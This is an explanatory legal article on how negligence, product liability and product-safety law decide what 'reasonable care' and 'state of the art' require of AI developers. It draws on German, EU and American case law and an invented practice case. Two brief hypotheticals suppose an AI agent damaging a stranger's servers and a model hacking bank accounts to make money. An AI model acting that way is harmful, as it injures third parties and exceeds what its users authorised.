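# How courts and regulators decide what "state of the art" and reasonable care require of AI developers

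## What open-ended duties are and who gives them content

An open-ended duty is a legal duty that sets a standard of conduct, such as "reasonable care", "appropriate measures" or "the state of the art", without listing the acts that would satisfy it. Much of the law that bears on AI developers takes this form. For example, a company that trains a large model and sells access to it owes reasonable care to the people it might injure, but that duty does not specify which tests to run before release. A jury, a judge, a regulator or a committee of engineers must later decide what the duty requires. The body of law determines who decides and whether they do so before or after an accident.

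### Rules and open-ended duties

Road traffic supplies the usual comparison. "Drive below 50 km/h" is a rule. The driver can check it on the dashboard, a police officer can check it with a radar gun, and neither has to weigh anything. "Drive with reasonable care" is an open-ended duty. The right speed depends on the rain, the brakes and the children on the pavement, so somebody has to judge. (Legal theorists usually call such a duty a "standard", a word that also means a written technical document, which is why the longer name is safer.)

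In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analysed the choice between rules and open-ended duties as a question of cost and timing. Lawmakers work out what a rule demands before anyone acts, which makes rules expensive to create. With an open-ended duty they leave that work for later, and the expense falls on the people who have to guess what the duty means and on the courts that apply it to past conduct. People are also more likely to comply with a rule, because they can find out more easily what it demands. A rule is drafted once, whereas an open-ended duty has to be interpreted each time it applies, so rules are most worthwhile where the same situation recurs constantly, as on roads. By contrast, only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and each new model raises questions that the last one did not.

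The speed of change matters even more. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, describes the "pacing problem", in which American agencies now need so much analysis and legal review to issue a rule that the technology has often changed by the time the rule takes effect. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, add that detailed rules require more knowledge to write. A legislator can write "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" without knowing how to achieve it, but to require developers to test every model under a named protocol, the legislator has to know that the protocol works and will keep working. Detailed rules also tempt companies to do only what the rules specify.

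Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with principles, under close oversight, and gradually moving towards rules. They say this advice assumes, among other things, that regulators can judge a company's safety practices better than they can write detailed rules for them, and that developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. They accept that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

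Dickinson instead uses this flexibility to argue for fewer new statutes and more reliance on courts applying general law. That seems to put too much confidence in courts, which can update the law only in cases they decide. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a lawsuit can take years or even decades to reach judgment, and that the vast majority of viable claims settle first.

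An open-ended duty makes it harder to know what the law requires, as the Montana Supreme Court's *State of Montana v. Rudy Stanko* (1998) shows. In the 1990s Montana's speed law required drivers to go no faster than was "reasonable and proper under the conditions". One Sunday morning in March 1996, a patrolman followed Stanko's new Camaro for about eight miles at a steady 85 miles per hour, on a dry road with almost no traffic, and gave him a ticket. The patrolman thought 85 was unreasonable but offered no view on what speed would have been reasonable. When the judges asked at the hearing, the state's Attorney General could not name a reasonable speed either, and answered that it depended on the conditions and, in the end, on the discretion of whichever of some 190 officers was on duty.

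The court held the speed clause void for vagueness, a ground for striking down criminal laws too unclear for ordinary people to tell what they prohibit. The judges split four to three, according to the Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015), and numerical limits followed some months later. The open-ended duty remained alongside those limits. The Montana Legislature's *Montana Code Annotated 2003* (2003) required drivers to obey the posted maximum and also slow to whatever speed was "reasonable and prudent" in the conditions.

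The Montana Supreme Court ruled narrowly, objecting to punishing people for speed alone without telling them what speed was illegal. Prosecutors could still use the careless and reckless driving laws, which also set no numerical limits, to charge anyone who lost control of a car or endangered others. So the objection is strongest when the state punishes conduct that has not yet hurt or endangered anybody. One state's decision about motorists does not settle whether the objection would also apply to a regulator who fines a well-advised company.

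### Three bodies of law

Three bodies of law impose open-ended duties on AI developers, and they differ in who does the judging.

| Body of law | Who decides what the duty required | When | What follows from a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A judge or jury | After someone suffers harm | The careless party pays damages |
| Product liability | A judge or jury | After someone suffers harm | The producer pays damages, in some systems without proof of carelessness |
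| Product safety regulation | A regulator, often relying on technical standards that a committee wrote in advance | Before harm, or without any | Fines, orders to change the product, withdrawal from the market |

**Negligence** is the law of careless injury. In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) writes that an American claimant must prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities: the defendant owed a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the harm, and the harm is of a kind that courts compensate.

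A duty of care is seldom hard to establish. As van der Merwe and colleagues explain, a company owes care to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, whether or not they have a contract with it. The requirement of harm limits claims more strictly. Injury to people and damage to property count, but courts often reject claims for lost profits alone. A driver who runs a red light and hits nobody may get a traffic ticket but is not liable for negligence, because nobody was harmed. Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it is not too remote from the breach. Choi gives little weight to the argument that a model's unpredictable behaviour breaks the causal chain. A company that releases a volatile system without proper controls remains responsible if it should have foreseen the general kind of harm, even if it did not expect the exact way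 the harm came about.

The remaining element is breach, where a court must decide what "reasonable" requires. The classic authority is *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an English case from 1837 about a haystack. The defendant had built a hay rick near the edge of his land, close to the plaintiff's two cottages. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire on its own, and for five weeks people warned him that this rick might. His stock was insured, and when advised to take the rick down, he said "he would chance it". He did open a chimney through the hay, which may have made matters worse. The rick caught fire, and the flames spread to his barn and stables and then to the cottages, which were destroyed.

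His lawyer argued that "ordinary prudence" was too uncertain a measure for a jury to use. The jury should have asked only whether the man had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgment, since he should not be liable for the "misfortune of not possessing the highest order of intelligence". Chief Justice Tindal rejected this complaint about vagueness, though the same complaint succeeded in Montana 161 years later. He replied that individual judgment was an even vaguer measure, because it was "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", and that juries had always been able to apply the standard of the caution a person of ordinary prudence would take.

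Lawyers call this an objective standard. It compares what the defendant did with what a reasonable person would have done in the same position, regardless of the defendant's sincerity or talent. Choi writes that, applied to AI, it would hold everyone who builds models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, to what a reasonably prudent AI modeller would know. Developers would not be excused for being unaware of a commonly used technique, or for sincerely believing that in-house tests were enough if a reasonable developer would not have believed it. But Choi would not expect the reasonable modeller to adopt cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice.

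Jurors in rural England in the 1830s knew about hay, but few jurors today know how to test a language model. Fathom, an AI governance organisation, regards this as a serious weakness of negligence law. Non-experts set the required level of care, and only after the injury. A juror may have to decide whether a company chose sensible tests ten years earlier, in a field that has changed so much that other companies can learn nothing from the verdict. Courts already face this problem. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, where a mother alleged that her son's dependency on a chatbot led to his suicide, the court allowed a negligence claim against the developer to proceed.

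*Acting with AI* (2026) suggests that courts should ask whether the developer of an AI agent built in specific, identifiable features for involving the user, rather than whether the agent's outputs were "reasonable". A jury could check this more easily, but the test is closer to a fixed rule, and its list of features would become outdated as rules do. Fathom worries that courts act late, but Van der Merwe and colleagues see an advantage in this. A court can look at one set of facts in detail, with expert evidence, and companies may find many courts harder to capture than a single agency. Both points can be right. Choi observes that reasonableness works well where a community broadly agrees on good practice and poorly where it is divided. Software developers have argued for decades about what good practice is, which leaves the jury to decide more of it for itself.

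**Product liability** makes producers pay for harm that their defective products cause. In the European Union this liability is strict, so the injured person does not have to prove carelessness. A new directive replaces the EU's 1985 rules and extends product liability to software and AI (Covington, 2025). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Fewer than four months before that date, Baird (2026) counted only three member states that had written the directive into national law and twelve more that had drafts.

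Open-ended language remains even when the law drops the question of care. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires, so a court still has to decide what people are entitled to expect of a coding assistant. American law has moved further back towards fault, and Choi notes that most American product liability now depends on ideas of reasonableness much like those in negligence. American courts have also, more often than not, declined to treat software as a "product" unless it forms part of a physical object. Van der Merwe and colleagues nevertheless see a realistic possibility that some states' courts will classify AI systems as products.

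**Product safety regulation** lets officials act before anyone is harmed. They can demand evidence of safety before a product goes on sale, or act against a company that has broken its obligations. The tools Schuett and colleagues list include licences, mandatory insurance and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) for use in advance, and fines and removal from the market for use afterwards. The EU's AI Act works partly in this way, with duties to evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks. Engineers on standards committees may work out much of the detail of such duties, because a regulator can treat a company that follows their standards as having met the legal requirement.

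Regulation also addresses harms that lawsuits handle badly. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the threat of damages gives it too little reason to guard against a catastrophe that would cost far more than that. For this reason, van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over liability if they could have only one, though they would prefer both. Courts generally treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient for reasonable care, so a developer that has complied may still lose a lawsuit brought by an injured claimant.

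### The practice case

The following case is an invention, with round numbers.

A developer releases a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on a user's behalf, without first commissioning an outside evaluation. Two of its four rivals commission such evaluations. The evaluation would have cost $20 million, including the cost of delay, and would have cut the chance of a $500 million loss to third parties from 2% to 0.5%. Six months before the release, researchers published a newer and better test, which no company uses. The agent then damages the servers of someone who is neither a customer nor a user.

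In an American court, the stranger would probably sue in negligence. Damage to servers is property damage, and the claim does not require a contract. Van der Merwe and colleagues discuss a similar hypothetical, in which a user tells a model to make money and it hacks into bank accounts. They find it plausible that the developer would be liable if it had failed to take reasonable precautions. The main dispute would be over breach, meaning whether reasonable care required the outside evaluation, or even the newer test.

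Under the EU directive, the stranger would have to show a defect but not carelessness. However, the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes property they use exclusively for professional purposes, so a business with ruined servers would have to rely on other national law. A regulator with the necessary powers could have intervened on the day of release, before the agent touched anyone's servers.

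The outcome may differ between the EU AI Act and the American statutes, but the facts raise the same questions under each, and it helps to take them in this order:

1. Which level of practice does the wording of the duty demand: what companies ordinarily do, the best that any of them does, or the newest published test?
2. What did the developer know about the danger, and what should it have found out?
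3. What do other developers do, and does it help this one that two of its four rivals also went without an outside evaluation?
4. Was the evaluation worth $20 million, given the risk it would have removed?
5. Did a written standard call for an outside evaluation, and what legal force did that standard have?
6. Had a regulator already turned the general duty into a specific demand?
7. How can the stranger, or the regulator, prove the breach?

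## Which level of practice the wording demands

Laws that require companies to keep up with technology use similar-sounding phrases that German lawyers treat as three separate levels. The least demanding is "generally accepted rules of technology", followed by "the state of the art" and then "the state of science and technology". The distinction comes from a dispute over a nuclear reactor, but lawyers now apply it to unrelated subjects such as email encryption.

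### The three levels in the Kalkar decision

In December 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor, a type that produces plutonium as it runs, at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. The owner of a farm less than a mile away sued to overturn the permit. The Atomic Energy Act allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". The state's higher administrative court thought parliament had to supply more concrete criteria for something so dangerous, and it referred the question to a higher court.

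In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act. It explained how much the Act's wording demanded by comparing it with two milder phrases.

"Generally accepted rules of technology" is the lowest level. Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that a technique at this level has been proven in practice and has the support of most experts, but need not be the best available. Published technical standards, such as the German DIN norms, are presumed to be accepted rules until someone shows otherwise. The level is easy to apply because an agency or court only has to find out what most practising engineers think, and an expert can describe that view or produce the standard. But, as the judges noted, accepted rules lag behind the technology.

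"State of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) is only the middle level, although English speakers tend to use the phrase for the most advanced technique available. A technique can reach this level before most engineers recognise it and before long use has confirmed it. This makes the facts harder to establish, because the agency or court can no longer rely on what most engineers accept. It must compare the competing techniques and decide which works best, even if the engineers disagree. Experience still matters under Germany's emissions statute, which Schmitz quotes. The statute defines the state of the art by signs that an advanced process is suitable in practice, and gives special weight to comparable processes that have already worked in operation.

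"State of science and technology", the standard in the Atomic Energy Act, is the highest level. It follows the latest scientific knowledge and, as Schmitz points out, requires the necessary precautions even if they are not yet technically feasible. If nobody knows how to build a necessary precaution, the plant therefore does not get a licence.

With all three phrases, parliament leaves agencies to decide what is required, and courts too if someone sues. At the top level, most of that decision stays with the agency. The Kalkar judges thought the executive better equipped than parliament to assess risks and keep adjusting the precautions. In its 1985 decision on a planned plant at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court added that judges may not replace the agency's assessment of a scientific dispute with their own, according to a lawsuit brief published by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation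 opposed to nuclear weapons.

The judges found so loose a phrase constitutional because Parliament had itself taken the fundamental decision to allow nuclear power, and because the precision a law needs depends on its subject. In technical safety, they reasoned, fixed rules would do harm. A rigid standard, if anyone could write one, would soon hold protection below what engineers had learned to provide. The judges preferred a phrase whose demands rise with knowledge, which they called a "dynamic protection of fundamental rights", and accepted some legal uncertainty in exchange. They let the agency tolerate a residual risk, but the more serious the possible harm, the lower the probability of an accident had to be.

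Twenty years later, the Montana Supreme Court reached the opposite result about "reasonable and proper" driving. The two decisions conflict less than they appear to, because a reactor company learns from the licensing agency what the law's wording requires before it builds, while Rudy Stanko found out from a traffic ticket. A developer of frontier AI models in the EU does not need a licence to release one, so the German reasoning applies less well to it than to a power plant operator.

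### How a technique changes level

The levels are fixed, but techniques move from one to another. Working with the EU's cybersecurity agency, Bartels, Barth and colleagues (2023) turned the Kalkar scheme into a scoring method for the German IT security association TeleTrusT. Experts answer set questions about how far specialists recognise a security measure and how well proven it is in practice. Each question has three possible answers, one for each level, and the average score places the measure on a chart.

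In their account, a measure begins in research, becomes state of the art when it enters the market, and becomes a generally accepted rule once it has spread and standards describe it. Companies should stop using a measure when specialists lose faith in it, for example because attackers have broken it, even if it is still on sale. Market entry is fairly easy to date, but the later change from state of the art to accepted rule is much harder to date.

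A company can therefore fall below the state of the art without changing anything. Installing updates is not enough, so Bartels and colleagues want companies to compare their measures regularly with the alternatives on the market. Whether the law requires this depends on when it applies the standard. The EU's data protection regulation refers to the state of the art both when a company chooses its methods and while it processes the data. Product liability law generally applies the standard as of the day the product went on the market.

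Sources disagree on whether a company's own resources affect the level of practice required. *SMART* (2022), a paper on rating the readiness of security technology, takes the individual operator's means into account. Schmitz calls the criterion purely objective, as do Bartels and colleagues. The objective reading fits the data protection regulation better, because the regulation lists the cost of implementation separately from the state of the art, which would be largely redundant if the state of the art already included cost.

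### The airbag judgment

In April 2003 two side airbags in a BMW 330d went off without a collision. The driver said he had hit a pothole or swerved onto the unpaved verge, and that the airbags injured his carotid artery and led to a stroke. An expert reported that carmakers could prevent such misfires, for example with ultrasonic sensors around the car that confirm contact with an object before the airbags fire. The appeal court in Jena still rejected the claim. It considered such improvements elaborate, expensive and "not state of the art".

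Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned that decision in *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009). It held that a manufacturer must take the safety measures that the newest state of science and technology makes possible when the product goes on the market, provided they are also reasonable. The court expressly refused to equate that level with usual industry practice, because a whole industry can fall behind technical development.

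Those are almost the words of the Atomic Energy Act, but they set a lower level. The Bundesgerichtshof considers a safer design possible only when established expert knowledge offers a solution that works in practice, which normally means one ready for series production. A manufacturer does not have to adopt an idea that exists only on paper or is still in trials. If no safe design exists, the court weighs the danger against the product's usefulness to decide whether the manufacturer may sell it at all. "Science and technology" in a car case is therefore close to the middle level of Kalkar. The main difference from the market test in Bartels and colleagues is that a design can be ready for production before anyone sells it.

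Courts consider cost afterwards, when deciding whether a measure can reasonably be required. The greater the danger, the more the manufacturer has to do, and threats to life or health justify more expensive measures than threats to property. Courts weigh the danger against production costs, sales prospects and the ratio of cost to benefit. The appeal court in Jena could have found the sensors too expensive, but it had not established the necessary facts. It reasoned instead that the sensors were beyond the state of science and technology, yet it also accepted that they were technically possible. This was a contradiction, because a measure that engineers can already build is within that state. The higher court thought the Jena judges had probably misunderstood "technically possible" or substituted industry custom for the required level, and sent the case back.

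### Three American meanings

American product cases add a difficulty because the phrase "state of the art" has several meanings in them. Defendants often use it to argue that nobody could have expected a safer design at the time. The argument is obviously strong for very early products. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane, for example, had no seat belts (Ausness, *Fasten Your Seat Belt, Orville!*) because it had no seats.

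The Texas case *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* shows how much can depend on the meaning a judge chooses. In May 1973, a fishing boat struck a partly submerged tree stump, throwing Samuel Bailey into the water. The propeller killed him, either as he fell or when the boat, its motor still running, turned back towards the stump.

Bailey's family sued the seller in strict liability, arguing that the boat should have had a kill switch, which stops the motor when the driver falls out. Racing boats had used homemade versions for 30 years. The inventor George Horton had designed a simple one, with a cord from the driver's body to the ignition key, and had applied for a patent two months before the sale. But Horton kept the idea secret until he received the patent in 1974, and several witnesses testified that no shop sold kill switches in 1973. The jury did not find the boat defective. An intermediate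 court then ordered a new trial because it held that evidence about whether kill switches were available concerned only the seller's care, which is irrelevant in strict liability.

McGee's majority opinion for the Texas Supreme Court in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* (1980) restored the verdict. It distinguishes custom, which is what the industry does, from the state of the art, which covers the scientific knowledge, economics and practical obstacles at the time of manufacture. In this sense, the phrase refers to feasibility. The claimant's best evidence is that someone was already using the safer design, but evidence that the design was known or could have been developed also counts. The defendant can reply that the design was impossible, too expensive or not yet ready to install. Because the family had introduced evidence that kill switches were feasible, the jury was entitled to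 hear the seller's answer.

Campbell's dissent in *Boatland of Houston, Inc. v. Bailey* defines the state of the art as what the industry knows. The kill switch was cheap and mechanically simple, and the idea was about seventy years old. The boat's manufacturer admitted that he could have made one but had not thought of it. Campbell thought the majority had admitted evidence of industry custom as evidence of the state of the art, since shops had no switches to sell only because the industry had not bothered to make them.

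On these facts the choice of meaning nearly decides the case. The boat met the state of the art if the term means custom, and fell short if it means knowledge, while feasibility leaves the question to the jury. McGee's version is a sensible middle position, but Campbell has the better argument about this evidence, at least as applied to the manufacturer. The fact that nobody sells a device is good evidence of what a retailer could have done, but much weaker evidence of what a firm with its own engineers could have done. AI developers build many of their own tests and safeguards, so in this respect they resemble the manufacturer more than the retailer.

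### "Generally acknowledged" in the law on medical devices

The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to make devices safe, taking into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The German version, *der allgemein anerkannte Stand der Technik*, combines the adjective from Kalkar's lowest level with the noun from its middle one.

Manufacturers usually take their definition of the state of the art from ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Its 2019 edition describes the state of the art as the "developed stage of technical capability at a given time", based on consolidated findings of science, technology and experience. Germany's standards body uses nearly the same sentence in its drafting rules, according to the Bayerische Architektenkammer, Bavaria's chamber of architects. But a note in ISO 14971 lowers the level by equating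 the state of the art with what people in technology and medicine currently accept as good practice, which "does not necessarily imply the most technologically advanced solution". The note adds that this is sometimes called the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (2023) likewise concludes that "state of the art" in the medical device context seems closer to current good practice than to the highest feasible precaution. It criticises the definition as nearly circular, since it is unclear whether standards must match the state of technical capability or themselves determine what the state of the art is. If standards determine it, a committee could lower the legal requirement by writing a weak one. The paper also raises the opposite problem in AI, where a developer can always add one more safety measure, and questions whether the phrase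 gives a principled reason to stop.

### The wordings in the AI Act

The AI Act uses the medical device phrase in some places and not in others. Article 8 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to meet the Act's requirements, taking into account their purpose and the "generally acknowledged state of the art" in AI. Article 50, which requires providers to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, lists the phrase alongside technical feasibility and the costs of implementation, then adds "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards".

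Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's class for the most capable models. It requires their providers to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This wording omits "generally acknowledged" before "state of the art".

A lawyer arguing for a higher level would say that legislators who use different words in one statute normally mean different things, and that the more dangerous models deserve the stricter duty. This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because negotiators added the rules on general-purpose models late in the process and the omission may be accidental. The word "standardised" also suggests a lower level, since a protocol that one research group published last month is hardly standardised.

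The Act does not define either phrase. In a draft request to the standards bodies, quoted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, the European Commission said that the state of the art need not include research that is still experimental or technologically immature. That rules out the very top of the Kalkar scheme but does not settle which lower level applies. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice sets a higher standard, the "forefront of relevant research, governance and technology", but Eder, Oueslati and colleagues (2026) note in *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* that neither the Act nor the Code explains how to determine which measures qualify.

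| Phrase and where it applies | Level it sets | Typical proof | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology (German law) | What most practitioners accept and have used successfully | Technical standards, expert evidence of the majority view | Agency or court |
| Generally acknowledged state of the art (medical devices; AI Act, Articles 8 and 50) | Current good practice in the medical device sense | Standards, professional guidance, comparable products | Certifying bodies and regulators, then courts |
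| State of the art (German law) | The most effective technique available | Comparison of available techniques, evidence that they work | Agency or court, with experts |
| State of the art (AI Act, Article 55) | Undefined; arguably above common practice | Recognised protocols, evaluation research | AI Office, then the EU courts |
| State of the art (majority in *Boatland*) | What was feasible at the time of manufacture | Actual use, prototypes, patents, cost estimates | Jury |
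| Newest state of science and technology (German product liability) | Safer designs ready for production, whether or not anyone uses them | Expert evidence of readiness | Court |
| State of science and technology (German nuclear licensing) | Latest scientific knowledge, feasible or not | Current research | Licensing agency, with limited court review |

Other phrases make cost part of the level of practice they require. "Reasonably practicable", from British workplace safety law, does so openly, and "best available techniques", from EU law on industrial emissions, covers only techniques that an industry can adopt on economically viable terms.

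### The two tests in the practice case

The developer in the practice case skipped an outside evaluation that two of its four rivals commission. It also skipped a newer, better test that nobody uses.

The outside evaluation probably belongs at the middle level, the German state of the art, because it is available and two companies rely on it. It is doubtful that it also counts as a generally accepted rule, the lowest Kalkar level, since only two companies in five use it, counting the developer itself. However, that level depends on what most practitioners think, and most evaluation experts might well regard outside testing as necessary even while most companies avoid paying for it. A survey of experts or a published standard would settle this better than a count of companies.

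The newer test is harder to classify. It is certainly part of the state of science and technology in the nuclear sense, and certainly not "generally acknowledged". Under the airbag judgment, its status would depend on whether it was ready for use. Car parts need tooling and factories, but a software test can be ready on the day its code is published. The developer could fairly call it a drawing-board idea if it has been tried only on small models, but would struggle to do so if it has already worked on models of similar size. In Texas the stranger could offer the published test as evidence of what was feasible, and the developer could answer that six months was too short to adapt it. In an American negligence case, reasonable care would probably not require a test this new, on Choi's account.

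When a party has mistaken the level, its evidence usually shows it. If the duty refers to the state of the art, a developer might call a witness to say that two rivals also release agents without outside evaluation. That is evidence of custom, which has some bearing on what the industry accepts but hardly any on which evaluation works best. The Jena court appears to have substituted custom for the state of the art in the same way. The stranger would make the reverse mistake by using a six-month-old research paper to prove a breach of a duty to follow *generally acknowledged* practice. Arguing that the evaluation was "not state of the art because it cost $20 million" is a different mistake, because in the German cases the price matters to whether a measure is reasonable, not to whether it is possible.

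The mistake of treating an industry's best practice as the state of the art is harder to notice when an official body has approved that practice. The BSI, Germany's federal office for information security, holds that nobody can define the state of the art conclusively for every case, and it lets industry associations propose standards for their own sectors. Schmitz observes that associations have an interest in getting approval for what they already consider best practice, which may fall short of the state of the art. The water industry obtained the first such approval in 2017, and Bartels and colleagues could not tell which criteria the industry had used to choose its measures or the BSI had used to accept them.

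## What the developer knew or should have found out

Whether a developer took enough care depends partly on what it knew about the danger. Courts count both actual knowledge and constructive knowledge, which is what the company should have known but didn't. They also have to fix a date, because a risk that nobody recognised at release may be common knowledge by the time of the trial. In negligence cases, that date is when the company acted. Strict liability is less straightforward, because if the manufacturer's care does not matter, perhaps its ignorance should not either. New Jersey's highest court took that view in 1982 and mostly abandoned it two years later.

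### Asbestos and grey teeth

In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered six combined lawsuits over asbestos, whose dust can cause cancer and lung scarring decades after a worker breathes it. Pipefitters, power company workers and the widows of others sued the manufacturers for failing to warn them, in some cases over exposure that may have begun in the 1930s. The manufacturers said that until the 1960s American doctors thought the dust endangered only workers in asbestos textile mills, who breathed much more of it. A judge in Texas had already attributed knowledge of the danger to the industry from as early as the mid-1930s. Without resolving that dispute, the New Jersey court assumed that the manufacturers were right about the history and still refused to let them argue that the danger was undiscoverable.

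Justice Pashman reasoned that a product without a necessary warning is unsafe regardless of what anyone knew at the time, and that strict liability concerns the product, not the manufacturer's conduct. He also gave practical reasons. Manufacturers can insure against injuries and add the premium to their prices, whereas sick workers would bear the whole loss. Knowledge about a product depends partly on how much its industry spends on safety research, so a company that has to pay for undiscovered hazards has more reason to look for them. A trial over what scientists could have known in some past year would also require experts in the history of science to speculate before jurors who might not understand the concept of knowability.

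In the second case, Carol Ann Feldman's teeth turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her a tetracycline antibiotic when she was small. He said it was Declomycin, which he prescribed for her at least seven times between the autumn of 1960 and the end of 1963. The manufacturer, Lederle, did not add a warning about tooth discolouration until December 1963, and argued that nobody had known of the side effect when it issued its earlier literature.

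In *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court accepted the principle behind this argument but not Lederle's account of the facts. A manufacturer has to warn only of dangers that it knew or should have known about when it distributed the product. Justice Schreiber wrote that a warning about an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing". He noted that many legal scholars had criticised the asbestos ruling and that drugs are important for health. He also suspected that the asbestos manufacturers might have had early hints from non-scientific sources, although nobody had argued this in the 1982 case.

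In strict liability cases, however, the manufacturer now had to prove that information about the danger was not reasonably available or obtainable. The court thought this fair because the manufacturer knows the field, often does its own testing and profits from the sale. This partly answers Pashman's worry about speculative trials. They remain expensive, but the manufacturer loses if the history of the science is unclear. Schreiber's later opinion does not really address Pashman's other main point. Pashman had conceded that failing to warn of an unknowable danger is not unreasonable conduct, and asked whether the company or the injured worker should pay for the resulting harm.

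The court confined the asbestos decision to its circumstances rather than overruling it, and the rule has survived for asbestos. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey still denied asbestos manufacturers the defence in *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), and the New Jersey Supreme Court still relied on Pashman's reasoning in *Arthur G. Whelan v. Armstrong International, Inc* (2020).

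### What a manufacturer should have known

For AI developers, the most useful part of *Feldman* is its account of constructive knowledge. The court holds a manufacturer to the standard of an expert in the field. The manufacturer has to keep reasonably up to date with research on its product and may have to run its own tests. Both published science and customer complaints count. If enough doctors had written to Lederle about stained teeth, the company would have had to issue a warning on the basis of their letters alone.

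The manufacturer also cannot wait for proof. By 1960 researchers had found that tetracycline built up in the bones and teeth of laboratory animals, and a 1959 article reported dark stains in 40 of 50 children with cystic fibrosis who had taken massive doses. Lederle's expert replied that these were unusual patients and that only controlled studies could have settled the matter, which would have meant waiting for permanent teeth to come through. Schreiber asked whether the available information supported a reasonable inference that the danger was likely to exist, a much lower standard than proof.

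The appeal depended on when Lederle knew of the danger. The trial judge had asked what it knew in 1960, when the treatment began. But Feldman kept taking the drug until the end of 1963, and in November 1962 Lederle had written to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposing a warning for all its tetracyclines. The FDA replied that there was practically no clinical evidence against Declomycin itself, but this did not excuse Lederle, because the court read the regulations as allowing it to add a warning without waiting for approval. The court ordered a new trial, concluding that whatever a jury might think about 1960, Lederle knew of the danger throughout 1963 and was responsible at least for making the stains worse.

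### The European development risk defence

The EU's 1985 product liability directive made producers strictly liable but allowed what is usually called the development risk defence. A producer escaped liability by proving that, when it put the product into circulation, scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states could leave the defence out of their national law, and Finland and Luxembourg did so for all products.

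Britain's version of the defence depended on what a producer of similar products "might be expected" to have discovered. The European Commission sued because it thought this turned an objective test into a question about reasonable care. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95), decided in 1997, the Court of Justice dismissed the case because the Commission had not shown that British judges would misapply the Act. But the court read the defence narrowly. It presumes that a producer has the most advanced knowledge that exists, whatever the industry's normal practice, as long as that knowledge was accessible at the time.

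Advocate General Tesauro, who advised the court, illustrated accessibility with two imaginary articles. An American researcher publishes one in an international English-language journal, and an academic in Manchuria publishes the other in Chinese in a local journal. Tesauro thought it unrealistic to expect a European producer to know of the second. He also thought that a single scientist's published warning could be enough to make a risk foreseeable, even if most of the field disagreed. AI developers will seldom succeed in arguing that research was inaccessible, since researchers in their field mostly publish in English and put their papers online as soon as they finish them.

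The English High Court went further in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known since the 1970s that some donated blood carried an unidentified hepatitis virus, but for part of the period when the claimants were infected, no test could show which bags carried it. Mr Justice Burton held that the defence covers only unknown risks. Once a producer knows that some units have a defect, it supplies them at its own risk, even if nobody can identify the defective ones. An Amsterdam court had decided the opposite in 1999, in a case about HIV in blood that the available tests could not detect.

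How far Burton's reasoning applies to AI depends on how specifically a court describes the risk. Every developer knows that models sometimes do harmful things that nobody predicted. If that general knowledge is enough to defeat the defence, it will almost never help developers, but it often will if the court asks about the exact fault. The blood case only partly supports the broader description, because an infected bag was a faulty unit of a normally safe product, whereas every copy of a model has the same fault, possibly one that nobody had described before. A court could sensibly take a middle course and ask whether researchers had already reported the same kind of failure in comparable models.

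### What the 2024 directive changes

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which replaces the 1985 rules, covers software, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It keeps the development risk defence but extends the period the defence covers. The manufacturer must prove that existing knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect when the product went on the market "or during the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control". A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, itself or through someone else. A company that runs a model on its own servers therefore controls it until it switches the model off.

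Courts will probably look at the date the product left the manufacturer's control, if that came after release, although the word "or" lets a producer argue that ignorance at release is enough. Because knowledge grows over time, the producer's reading would make the reference to later control redundant. It would also fit badly with the directive's test for defects, under which a court considers the moment the product left the manufacturer's control, if that came after the sale.

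A producer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. Under the 2024 directive, it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software within its control, from an update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety. But releasing a better version does not by itself make the old one defective.

Products that reached the market before 9 December 2026 stay under the 1985 rules. If a developer launched a hosted model in November 2026 and has changed it every few weeks since, courts will have to decide how large a change must be to make it a new product.

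Member states have until the same day to write the directive into national law, and many have been slow. In June 2026 only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). An August 2026 update to LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) listed three states that had adopted laws (Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania) and eight with published bills, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Baird's count from about the same time was similar, with a few more drafts. CMS's *Transposition Time* adds that Northern Ireland must also implement the directive, although it is outside the EU.

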